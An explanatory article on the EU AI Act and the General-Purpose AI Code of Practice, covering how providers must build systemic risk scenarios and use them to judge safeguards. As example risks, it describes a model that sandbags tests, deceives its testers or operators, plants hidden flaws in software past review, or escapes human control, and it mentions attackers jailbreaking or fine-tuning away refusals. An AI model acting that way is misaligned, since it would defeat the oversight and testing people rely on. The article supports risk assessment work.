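# Systemic risk scenarios required of general-purpose AI providers under the EU Code of Practice

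## Which companies are covered, and what does EU law ask of them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. Chapter V concerns the large models on which companies build such products, and places duties on the firms that develop them. Those duties are short and abstract, so the Act also provides for codes of practice that spell out how a company can fulfil them. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. By signing its Safety and Security chapter, companies with the most advanced models commit to writing systemic risk scenarios, among other things. These scenarios describe how a serious risk from a model might materialise,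 and the companies base their analysis of that risk on them.

### Which models count

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the Act defines both parts of that phrase. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clear examples. As a working test, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary steps of computer arithmetic.

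A provider is the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. A firm that only builds an application on someone else's model is not the model's provider. A firm that modifies or fine-tunes the model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies between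 the model's developer and the final user. The first condition is the most restrictive. If older and weaker models could cause a harm such as mass spam just as easily, that harm arguably falls outside the definition, however many people it reaches.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so legislators added training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model. Article 52, as reproduced in *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. If the provider does not, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk.

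More and more models pass the fixed threshold. The independent experts who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* raised this problem in an accompanying statement. They had assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, or use criteria other than computation. The Commission can change the threshold and says it is under review. The outcome matters for the scenarios because a procedure designed for a handful of very well-funded laboratories may be a poor fit for a company with a small safety team.

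### The duties in Article 55

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55(1) adds four duties for those whose models carry systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
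- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.
- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

The scenarios are based on the legal duty to assess and mitigate risks. This duty covers risks that are merely possible, and it applies to a model's development as well as its release and use, so a provider may have to assess a model before any customer has used it. The article does not prescribe a method or an acceptable level of risk, and it does not use the word "scenario". One company could therefore produce a short memorandum and another a study of several hundred pages, and each could argue that it had complied with the law.

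Article 55(3) requires the authorities to keep confidential anything they obtain under these duties, including trade secrets. A provider's full risk assessment therefore does not become public when the AI Office receives it.

### How the Code came about

The Commission appointed independent experts in the autumn of 2024 to draft the Code and chair its working groups. The experts had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking, and the chairs and vice-chairs of three of the groups were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 experts drafted the whole Code. They wrote several drafts over nine months and took comments on each from providers, civil society and other specialists. The final text was published on 10 July 2025 in three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety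 and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

Drafting the Code was as much a negotiation as a technical exercise. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reported that providers, other businesses and civil society groups wanted the Code to promote different solutions. The chairs wrote of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Readers may discount that claim a little because the chairs were judging their own work.

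### What a signature is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signature does not legally create a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, though commentators often say it does. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the phrase in an explainer written shortly after the Code was published, and took it to mean that EU regulators will assume that a company which adheres to the Code complies with the Act.

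Until a harmonised standard is published, Article 55(2) allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their duties. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity, and only for the duties the standard covers. Adherence to the Code is evidence that the Commission may weigh, but according to the Code's statement of objectives, it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

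The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, removed any remaining doubt in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are not binding on their own, but this one is consistent with the operative wording of Article 55(2).

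The confusion may stem partly from a power the Commission no longer has. Article 56(6) of the EU AI Act originally allowed it to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision that puts a law into effect), giving the code "general validity within the Union". CSET expected the Commission to do so. The Omnibus deleted the power, on the reasoning that instruments with so little legal effect do not need formal approval. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have made that assessment for the Code, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the confirmation on 1 August 2025.

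The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. These advantages depend on how the Commission chooses to supervise, and they do not give signatories a legal presumption in their favour. If a signatory's scenarios are thin, the AI Office could still conclude that the company has failed to follow the Code, or that it has followed the Code but not assessed its risks properly.

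### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies and one partial signatory. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller or more specialised firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Pleias and ServiceNow.

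One company, Elon Musk's xAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

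The 21 names on the list are a poor guide to how many companies have to write scenarios, and the Commission does not break them down by chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk may sign the Safety and Security chapter if they wish. Some of the smaller firms may therefore have left it out, and others may have signed it without having a model it applies to. The chapter certainly covers the companies at the frontier. The chairs named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of what it covers, and CSET's examples of models above the threshold included xAI's Grok 3. All four companies have signed the chapter.

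Meta publicly refused to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the list. Companies that don't sign are still subject to Article 55. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Such a provider still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it has not promised to use scenarios and could argue that another method works as well. CSET thinks the Code would still be a useful guide to the depth and rigour the Commission expects. That seems right, since the AI Office will have the signatories' documents at hand for comparison.

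### The timetable

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for any model released from that day on. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that releases a new flagship model every few months comes under the rules with its next release, so the later deadline helps it only with its older models.

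The Commission could not enforce these obligations for the first year. Its enforcement powers, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that day. Providers who wrote their first scenarios before then did so under a legal duty but without the threat of a penalty.

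The Omnibus came into force a few days earlier, on 27 July 2026. It left Articles 51 to 55 alone, so the definition of systemic risk, the 10^25 presumption, the four duties and the start of enforcement are unchanged. Press accounts of "delayed" AI rules can easily mislead on this point, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

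### The four specified systemic risks

Signatories have to look for systemic risks of any kind that their models may pose. Four of them, the "specified systemic risks" of the chapter's Appendix 1.4, they must assess in every case:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes it much easier for someone to obtain or use such weapons or materials, or makes an attack or accident with them much worse.
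- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives its operators or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyber attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by finding software flaws or by automating their exploitation.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

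Of the four risks, only loss of control can arise without anyone intending harm at any stage, although chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also include accidents. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation chiefly involve a person misusing the model, so an assessment must consider who that person is and what they could have done without the model.

Beyond the four specified risks, a signatory's duties depend largely on what it finds. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside those four. But the Code requires a signatory to analyse such a threat, and write scenarios for it, only if its own search has identified the threat as a systemic risk from its model.

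## What exactly does the Code say about scenarios?

In the text published by the European Commission, Measure 2.2 of the Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to "develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each systemic risk they have identified. The measure is a single sentence, with no examples, template or list of what a scenario should contain, whereas the measure on risk estimation offers three sample formats.

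The glossary of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines a systemic risk scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The definition sets no minimum severity or probability and does not require an actor, a victim, a time span or a particular format. A single line about a terrorist group using the model to make a pathogen would meet it, as would a forty-page study.

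For the separate duty to protect a model against theft, the Code's glossary describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with good attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. The Code gives Signatories no such reference attacker for their scenarios, so what those scenarios must contain depends almost entirely on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted.

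### What "appropriate" means

In the glossary, a measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something even more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and by definition goes beyond best practice.

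"Suitable" and "necessary" are familiar from the proportionality test in EU law. Here they both set a standard for scenarios and limit how many a signatory must write. A scenario that is too vague to analyse is not suitable, and a signatory with nineteen good scenarios for a risk can decline to write a twentieth that would add nothing.

The reference to best practice is partly circular, because the companies that write the scenarios also set the standard for good ones through what they accept among themselves. If they all wrote superficial scenarios, those could come to count as best practice. The definition partly guards against this by requiring that the accepted methods also be the ones that best assess the risk.

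The Code requires scenarios only to be appropriate, while the neighbouring measures require model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art". On the wording alone, a signatory may write its scenarios to the level of ordinary best practice. However, in recital (a) of the chapter, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. It is also hard to see how a company could do state-of-the-art modelling based on a crude scenario.

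Other recitals give some indication of what scenarios should contain. Under recital (c), scrutiny and the detail of documentation should be proportionate to the risk, so a biological weapons scenario for a frontier model should be fuller than one for a marginal danger. Under recital (g), on precaution, signatories should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks, which suggests that scenarios should look some way beyond release.

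### From a scenario to a release decision

A signatory conducts the full assessment at least once before placing a model on the market. It does so again whenever it must update its Model Report, normally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

Suppose a signatory is preparing a model that is good at finding software flaws. Under Measure 2.1, it first lists possible risks in the areas covered by the Act's definition of systemic risk, from public health to society as a whole. It draws on general research, what it knows about this model and similar ones (including past incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office and bodies the Office endorses. It then considers the nature of each risk, for instance how quickly harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers the sources of the risk,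 including the model's capabilities and tendencies, the tools it can use, and the number, capacity and motivation of potential attackers. The signatory must assess cyber offence regardless of what it finds in this search, because cyber offence is one of the four specified systemic risks.

The next step is to develop the scenarios. In one, for example, a criminal group with little expertise might use the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software, write code to exploit it, and hold several hundred hospitals to ransom. The sources of risk from the previous step are an obvious basis for such a scenario, though Measure 2.2 does not require the signatory to use them.

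Measure 3.3 then makes the most direct use of scenarios in the chapter, requiring systemic risk modelling that must "build on" them. The signatory works out the pathway to harm, meaning the steps the group would have to complete before any hospital lost its data. The glossary notes that this is often called threat modelling, a term the drafters avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories may choose any modelling technique that is at least state of the art.

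Modelling runs alongside evaluations of the model and research into the wider threat, and these activities may overlap and repeat. Evaluations must include some open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour. If testers find that the model can also move through a hospital network unaided, the signatory will have to revise its account of the attack, and it would be sensible to revise the scenario too.

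Under Measure 3.4, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may do so in words, for example "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". The estimate is for the systemic risk as a whole, in this case cyber offence, not for each scenario. A signatory with six cyber scenarios must therefore combine them, but the Code prescribes no method. The signatory could add up the probabilities, take the worst case or form an overall impression, and these methods might give quite different results.

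The signatory then decides under Measure 4.1 whether the risk is acceptable, using the systemic risk tiers in its Framework. These tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may also incorporate risk estimates.

A scenario can lose its influence at this point. A company might define its critical cyber tier as a certain score on a hacking test, find that the model falls short, and declare the risk acceptable without reconsidering the hospital scenario. That would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the measure. In making the decision, the company must take into account the information from risk identification and analysis, which includes the scenarios. It must also justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and it can hardly do so without explaining what a model above the threshold would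 allow people to do.

The decision must also include a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and mitigations that someone may get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin, but again requires it to be "appropriate".

Finally, under Measure 4.2, the signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add mitigations and, as necessary, hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It then repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance steps, reviewing the hospital scenario again with the new mitigations in place.

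### Do signatories have to test safeguards against the scenarios?

Signatories' duty to test their mitigations against their scenarios comes from several provisions of the chapter read together, as no single sentence states it. Outside Commitment 2 and the glossary, the term "systemic risk scenario" appears only in Measure 3.3 on modelling, Appendix 2.2 on similarly safe models, and Appendix 3.2 on elicitation.

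The firmest link between scenarios and testing is in Appendix 3.2, which requires testers trying to bring out a model's full capability to at least match the skill of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. An amateur might only type requests into a chat window and rephrase them when the model refuses. A well-funded team might retrain the model on its own data to remove the refusals and then connect it to hacking tools. If a scenario features such a team, the testers must use similarly advanced methods.

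The choice of actor therefore affects the cost of testing, and a provider could be tempted to write scenarios about amateurs. The appendix limits the benefit of doing so, because matching the actor is only a minimum and testers must also use state-of-the-art techniques that reduce the chance of underestimating the model. Many loss-of-control scenarios involve no misuse actor, so testers have nobody to match. The general duties still apply to these scenarios, including the duty to minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers.

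Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to assess how well their mitigations work, including under attack, for example when someone tries to talk a model out of its restrictions or remove them by further training. How broadly and deeply they must test a mitigation depends on how heavily the decision to accept the risk relies on it. If a signatory considers the cyber risk acceptable only because a filter blocks requests for exploit code, it has to test that filter thoroughly. Appendix 3.3 does not mention scenarios, but the acceptance decision is based on an analysis that must build on them.

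Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to compare, in the Model Report, the systemic risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. The difference shows how much the mitigations reduce the risk. The signatory has to take its scenarios into account when it estimates a risk, so they should inform both estimates.

These provisions give good reason to think that a signatory must judge its mitigations with the scenarios in mind, but they do not clearly require a separate test for each scenario. A company could attack its filters with a standard set of tricks, report one before-and-after comparison for cyber offence as a whole, and argue that it has complied. That comparison would not show whether the filters would stop the hospital attackers in particular.

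The link to scenarios is weaker still for security mitigations, which protect the model against theft. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to specify the threat actors they want to keep out, but it does not tie those actors to the scenarios. A scenario in which a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards would connect the two, but no provision specifically requires signatories to write one.

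### Do the scenarios have to be in the Model Report?

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include, among other things, the risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the results of systemic risk modelling. The measure does not list the scenarios by name.

The opening words of the measure suggest that signatories should report their scenarios, although the list that follows omits them. They call for the results of risk identification and analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", and writing scenarios is one of the two elements of risk identification. The list begins with "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum set, so the omission is only weak evidence that scenarios can be left out. A signatory could still rely on the omission to report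 only the conclusions of its modelling and keep the scenarios in its own files.

The substance of the scenarios probably belongs in the report, because it would be very hard to describe a pathway to harm, or the assumptions behind a probability, without saying what the imagined event was. But a summary might be enough, and signatories that are small or medium-sized companies may give even less detail. The AI Office can ask for more.

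Signatories may also have to provide some of the same information under Measure 7.2. It requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the hospital scenario, one such condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way around the filter. If that happened, the signatory would have to update the report.

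### When a new model brings no new scenario

Scenarios also affect how much work a signatory has to do on its next model. Appendix 2.2 allows it to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular systemic risk, on three conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.
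- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from measurement error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe there is one.

For any risk where the model has this status, the signatory need not have independent external evaluators test the model before release or give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the model has the status for every identified risk, the signatory also need not update the Model Report every six months. It must still develop the scenarios, because it can make the comparison only after risk identification.

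The condition about scenarios is the least strict of the three. Signatories must build a sufficiently wide safety margin into their assessment of the benchmarks and of the differences between the models, but the appendix does not require one for their judgement about scenarios. Vague scenarios also make the condition easier to meet. "A criminal group uses the model for a cyber attack" applies equally well to successive generations of models, whereas a scenario that specifies the group's skills and the steps at which it needs help may change materially as soon as a new model can perform one more of those steps.

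A signatory may have no earlier scenarios to compare with, because a reference model can be one that was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025, and no company had to write scenarios under the Code for such a model. The signatory would then have to reconstruct them or rely on a general impression of what the older model made possible.

The other conditions mean the rule mainly helps with smaller or lightly modified versions of existing models, since a clearly more capable flagship would not meet the benchmark condition. The signatory must justify its use of the rule in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

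### What the third draft required

The third draft of the Code said much more about scenarios than the final version does. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented the draft on 11 March 2025 as the start of the last drafting round. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) explains that the independent experts added a measure devoted to scenarios because stakeholders had asked for clarification of how risk identification was supposed to work. The final Code, published four months later, left out most of that measure's detail.

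| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | At least one for each selected risk | An "appropriate" number for each identified risk |
| Content | Pathways to harm and sources of the risk | An "appropriate" level of detail |
| Uses to consider | Reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, whether negligent, reckless or wilful | No separate requirement for scenarios |
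| Risk modelling | One optional method for developing scenarios | A mandatory step that builds on the scenarios |
| Risk estimates | Must draw on the scenarios | Must take into account information from identification and analysis |
| Skill of testers | Matches the realistic skill of misuse actors, some of whom may be unable to elicit the model fully | At least matches the skill of misuse actors |
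| State of the art | Industry consensus, or methods that the AI Office confirms in guidance | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice |

Some of these changes kept or strengthened the duty. A signatory still needs scenarios for every identified risk, so the old minimum of one still applies in practice. The pathways to harm moved from the scenario to the modelling step, which is now compulsory. The draft had also stressed proportionality where the misuse actors in a scenario could not fully elicit a model's capabilities, and signatories have lost that argument for gentler testing.

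The final text mostly dropped details that an outsider could check. Under the draft, the AI Office could have checked any scenario for a pathway, a source of risk and a foreseeable use or misuse. Model evaluations also had to inform "systemic risk indicators" for the relevant scenarios. For the main risks, signatories were to use best efforts to make these indicators quantitative, so that they could track a model's progress towards the next tier. The final text has no equivalent.

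The experts may have dropped the numerical minimum because it was too easy to satisfy. In the third draft they had already removed performance indicators from many measures because they thought companies could game them, and a requirement of one scenario per risk has a similar weakness. This would not explain why they also dropped the pathways and sources.

A signatory could now argue that, because of the deletions, its scenarios no longer have to contain everything on the old list. The AI Office could answer that the purpose of a scenario has not changed, and that the draft is the best available description of what an appropriate scenario contains. That answer is convincing for pathways, which a signatory must specify anyway when it models the risk, but less convincing for the different kinds of misuse, which no longer appear in any measure on scenarios.

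### Guidance on how to read the Code

Under recital (i), signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. A reading of Measure 2.2 that makes scenarios useless for assessing risk would therefore be hard to defend, even if it were consistent with the wording.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, gives a fuller example of how to interpret the Code. The study examines Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers the surrounding provisions and related law, and then the text's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the second of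 which favours the reading that gives a provision practical effect. The study then looks at best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for implementation, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The same methods work reasonably well on scenarios. The ordinary meaning of Measure 2.2 settles very little, but the surrounding provisions are more helpful. Testers can match the misuse actors in a scenario only if it shows who they are and roughly what they can do. Without that information, part of Appendix 3.2 would have no effect, so for misuse risks *effet utile* supports requiring a minimum content that Measure 2.2 does not mention. The scenario must also be concrete enough for someone to model a pathway from it. Proportionality, however, favours requiring less. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues took it to mean that a measure must not impose an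 excessive burden for what it achieves, which would count against demanding dozens of long scenarios for a remote risk.

The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, provides less formal guidance and aims to have the Code applied coherently. At its third meeting, the Taskforce discussed how companies should identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Companies may need more help with these scenarios than with cyber attacks, whose steps are comparatively well understood.

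At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how usage data from released models can contribute to risk assessment, as CADE reported in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). From such data, a signatory could learn that it had imagined the wrong users or uses. The meeting also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some Frameworks, which allow a company to consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A company that invoked one could find the hospital attack just as plausible as before and still go ahead, arguing that the criminals could use a rival's model anyway.

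## How is a scenario built and used to judge safeguards?

The Code leaves signatories largely free to choose what a scenario contains and how to model it. They can draw on similar work that engineers in other dangerous industries have done for decades. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts split a possible reactor disaster into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole disaster.

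Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapted this tradition to AI. They divide risk modelling into scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They think it is a mistake to do the two separately, as companies and researchers often do. Without scenarios to guide them, people tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure, and a scenario with no estimates gives them no basis for weighing one safeguard against another.

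### The parts of a usable scenario

For Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario is an ordered chain of events. It starts with a hazard and the conditions that must already exist, continues through human actions and technical events, and ends in a concrete harm. It also marks where a barrier might hold or fail. The table gives two invented examples, one of misuse and one in which the model itself is the problem.

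| Part | Ransomware | Sabotage by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Actor or model failure | A criminal group with moderate skills | A model with goals that its testers missed |
| Starting point | The group opens an account and gets past the model's refusals | The developer lets the model write much of its internal software |
| Steps to harm | Enter a firm's network, spread through it, lock its files | Insert a hidden flaw, get it past review, wait for it to reach customers |
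| Target | Medium-sized firms | Companies and governments that use the developer's products |
| Size of the harm | €5m for each successful attack | Unclear, and possibly very large |
| Where mitigations act | Identity checks at the start, filters during the attack | Limited permissions at the start, human review before release |

The last row makes a scenario useful for judging safeguards. A filter on the developer's servers can interrupt the criminal group at several steps, but it can't stop someone who has stolen the model and runs a private copy. An analyst who has not written down where the filter acts could easily assume it stops both.

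*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a first attempt at such scenarios might look like. It is a template Framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code. The November 2025 version has 17 sample scenarios: four for cyber offence, two for chemical and biological weapons, eleven for loss of control and none for harmful manipulation. In one, an AI system finds several first-rate software exploits, which are then used in a destructive worm that spreads by itself through critical systems. In another, a model deliberately does badly in tests so that its developer underestimates it. The sabotage case in the table is similar to a third scenario, but simpler.

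Nine of these samples are a single sentence and none is longer than three, so they lack parts that an assessor would need. The power grid scenario describes the reconnaissance, the simultaneous attacks on substations and an outage of more than a week, but its only attacker is "an AI system", so a tester could not tell whose skills to match. The biological scenario does have an actor, someone with basic knowledge of biology, but it ends when that person has made a pathogen, before anyone is harmed. None of the 17 samples includes a probability. The cyber scenarios give the damage as "$X billion", whereas METR's older draft, written for the third draft of the Code, put the damage from the worm at $10bn to $100bn. METR warns that the scenarios are only examples and that it does not consider the template state of the art. A signatory that copied them would have a list of topics but would still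 have to do most of the modelling.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each yes-or-no question about what happens next. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model capable of very convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) without sufficient safeguards. The analyst asks whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, if so whether existing defences detect the new method, and if not whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The branches end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. To get the probability of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path to it, each conditional on the steps before.

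In a fault tree, the analyst starts with a bad outcome, such as a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, and works back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Causes joined by AND must all occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. For two independent causes joined by OR, the combined probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), so two routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 19%. Fault trees also show the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to produce the outcome, called minimal cut sets. If one of these sets contains a single failure, preventing the outcome depends on one safeguard.

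Analysts can join the two kinds of tree in a bow-tie diagram, with the critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The diagram places barriers that might prevent the event on the left, such as adversarial testing and limits on computing resources, and barriers that might limit the damage on the right, such as shutdown procedures and a prepared incident response. This layout makes it obvious when a company has put all its effort into one side.

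While all these methods identify things that fail, system-theoretic process analysis identifies harmful interactions between controllers, whether human or automatic. These interactions can occur even when no single part has broken. For example, an automatic checker might approve a disguised request for dangerous laboratory instructions, while the human who could overrule it receives the case too late.

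A Bayesian network is more flexible than a tree. Each node represents something uncertain, such as whether an attacker gets into a computer network, and arrows show which nodes influence which. One node can influence several others, so the network can represent a common cause, such as a capable model that helps with several steps at once. The analyst specifies the probability of each node's outcomes for every combination of outcomes at the nodes that feed into it, and can then update probabilities across the network when new evidence arrives, such as a test result or a real incident.

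This flexibility can require many estimates. Someone has to supply 1,024 separate probabilities for a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no influences. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard networks cannot contain loops. They therefore need extensions to represent feedback, such as when successful attacks lead firms to improve their defences, which changes the next attacks.

### How a test score becomes a probability

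Developers have plenty of test scores, but METR's template includes a note that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. For example, developers can't infer from a model's 60% score on a set of hacking puzzles how likely its user is to break into a bank. The usual way to relate scores to harm is expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists estimate quantities that nobody has measured.

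Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used it to build nine cyber scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper is a companion to the one by Touzet and colleagues, and several people worked on both. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then discarded combinations that were unrealistic or duplicated others, or where they expected AI to make little difference. The remaining nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between.

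For each scenario, they calculated an expected annual loss:

Expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They split the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 broad tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so the chance of overall success is

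P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps and B is the model's result on a benchmark. The team first estimated the factors for a world in which AI gave attackers negligible help, using incident data, reports from security firms and government agencies, and expert review. This baseline is what makes it possible to speak of uplift.

B incorporates the test scores. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and, in effect, asked experts how likely this kind of attacker would be to succeed at this step with help from a model that can complete a given task and every easier one.

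The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, but its ten factors and five levels of difficulty required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Each set contained a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

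For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five different specialists. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

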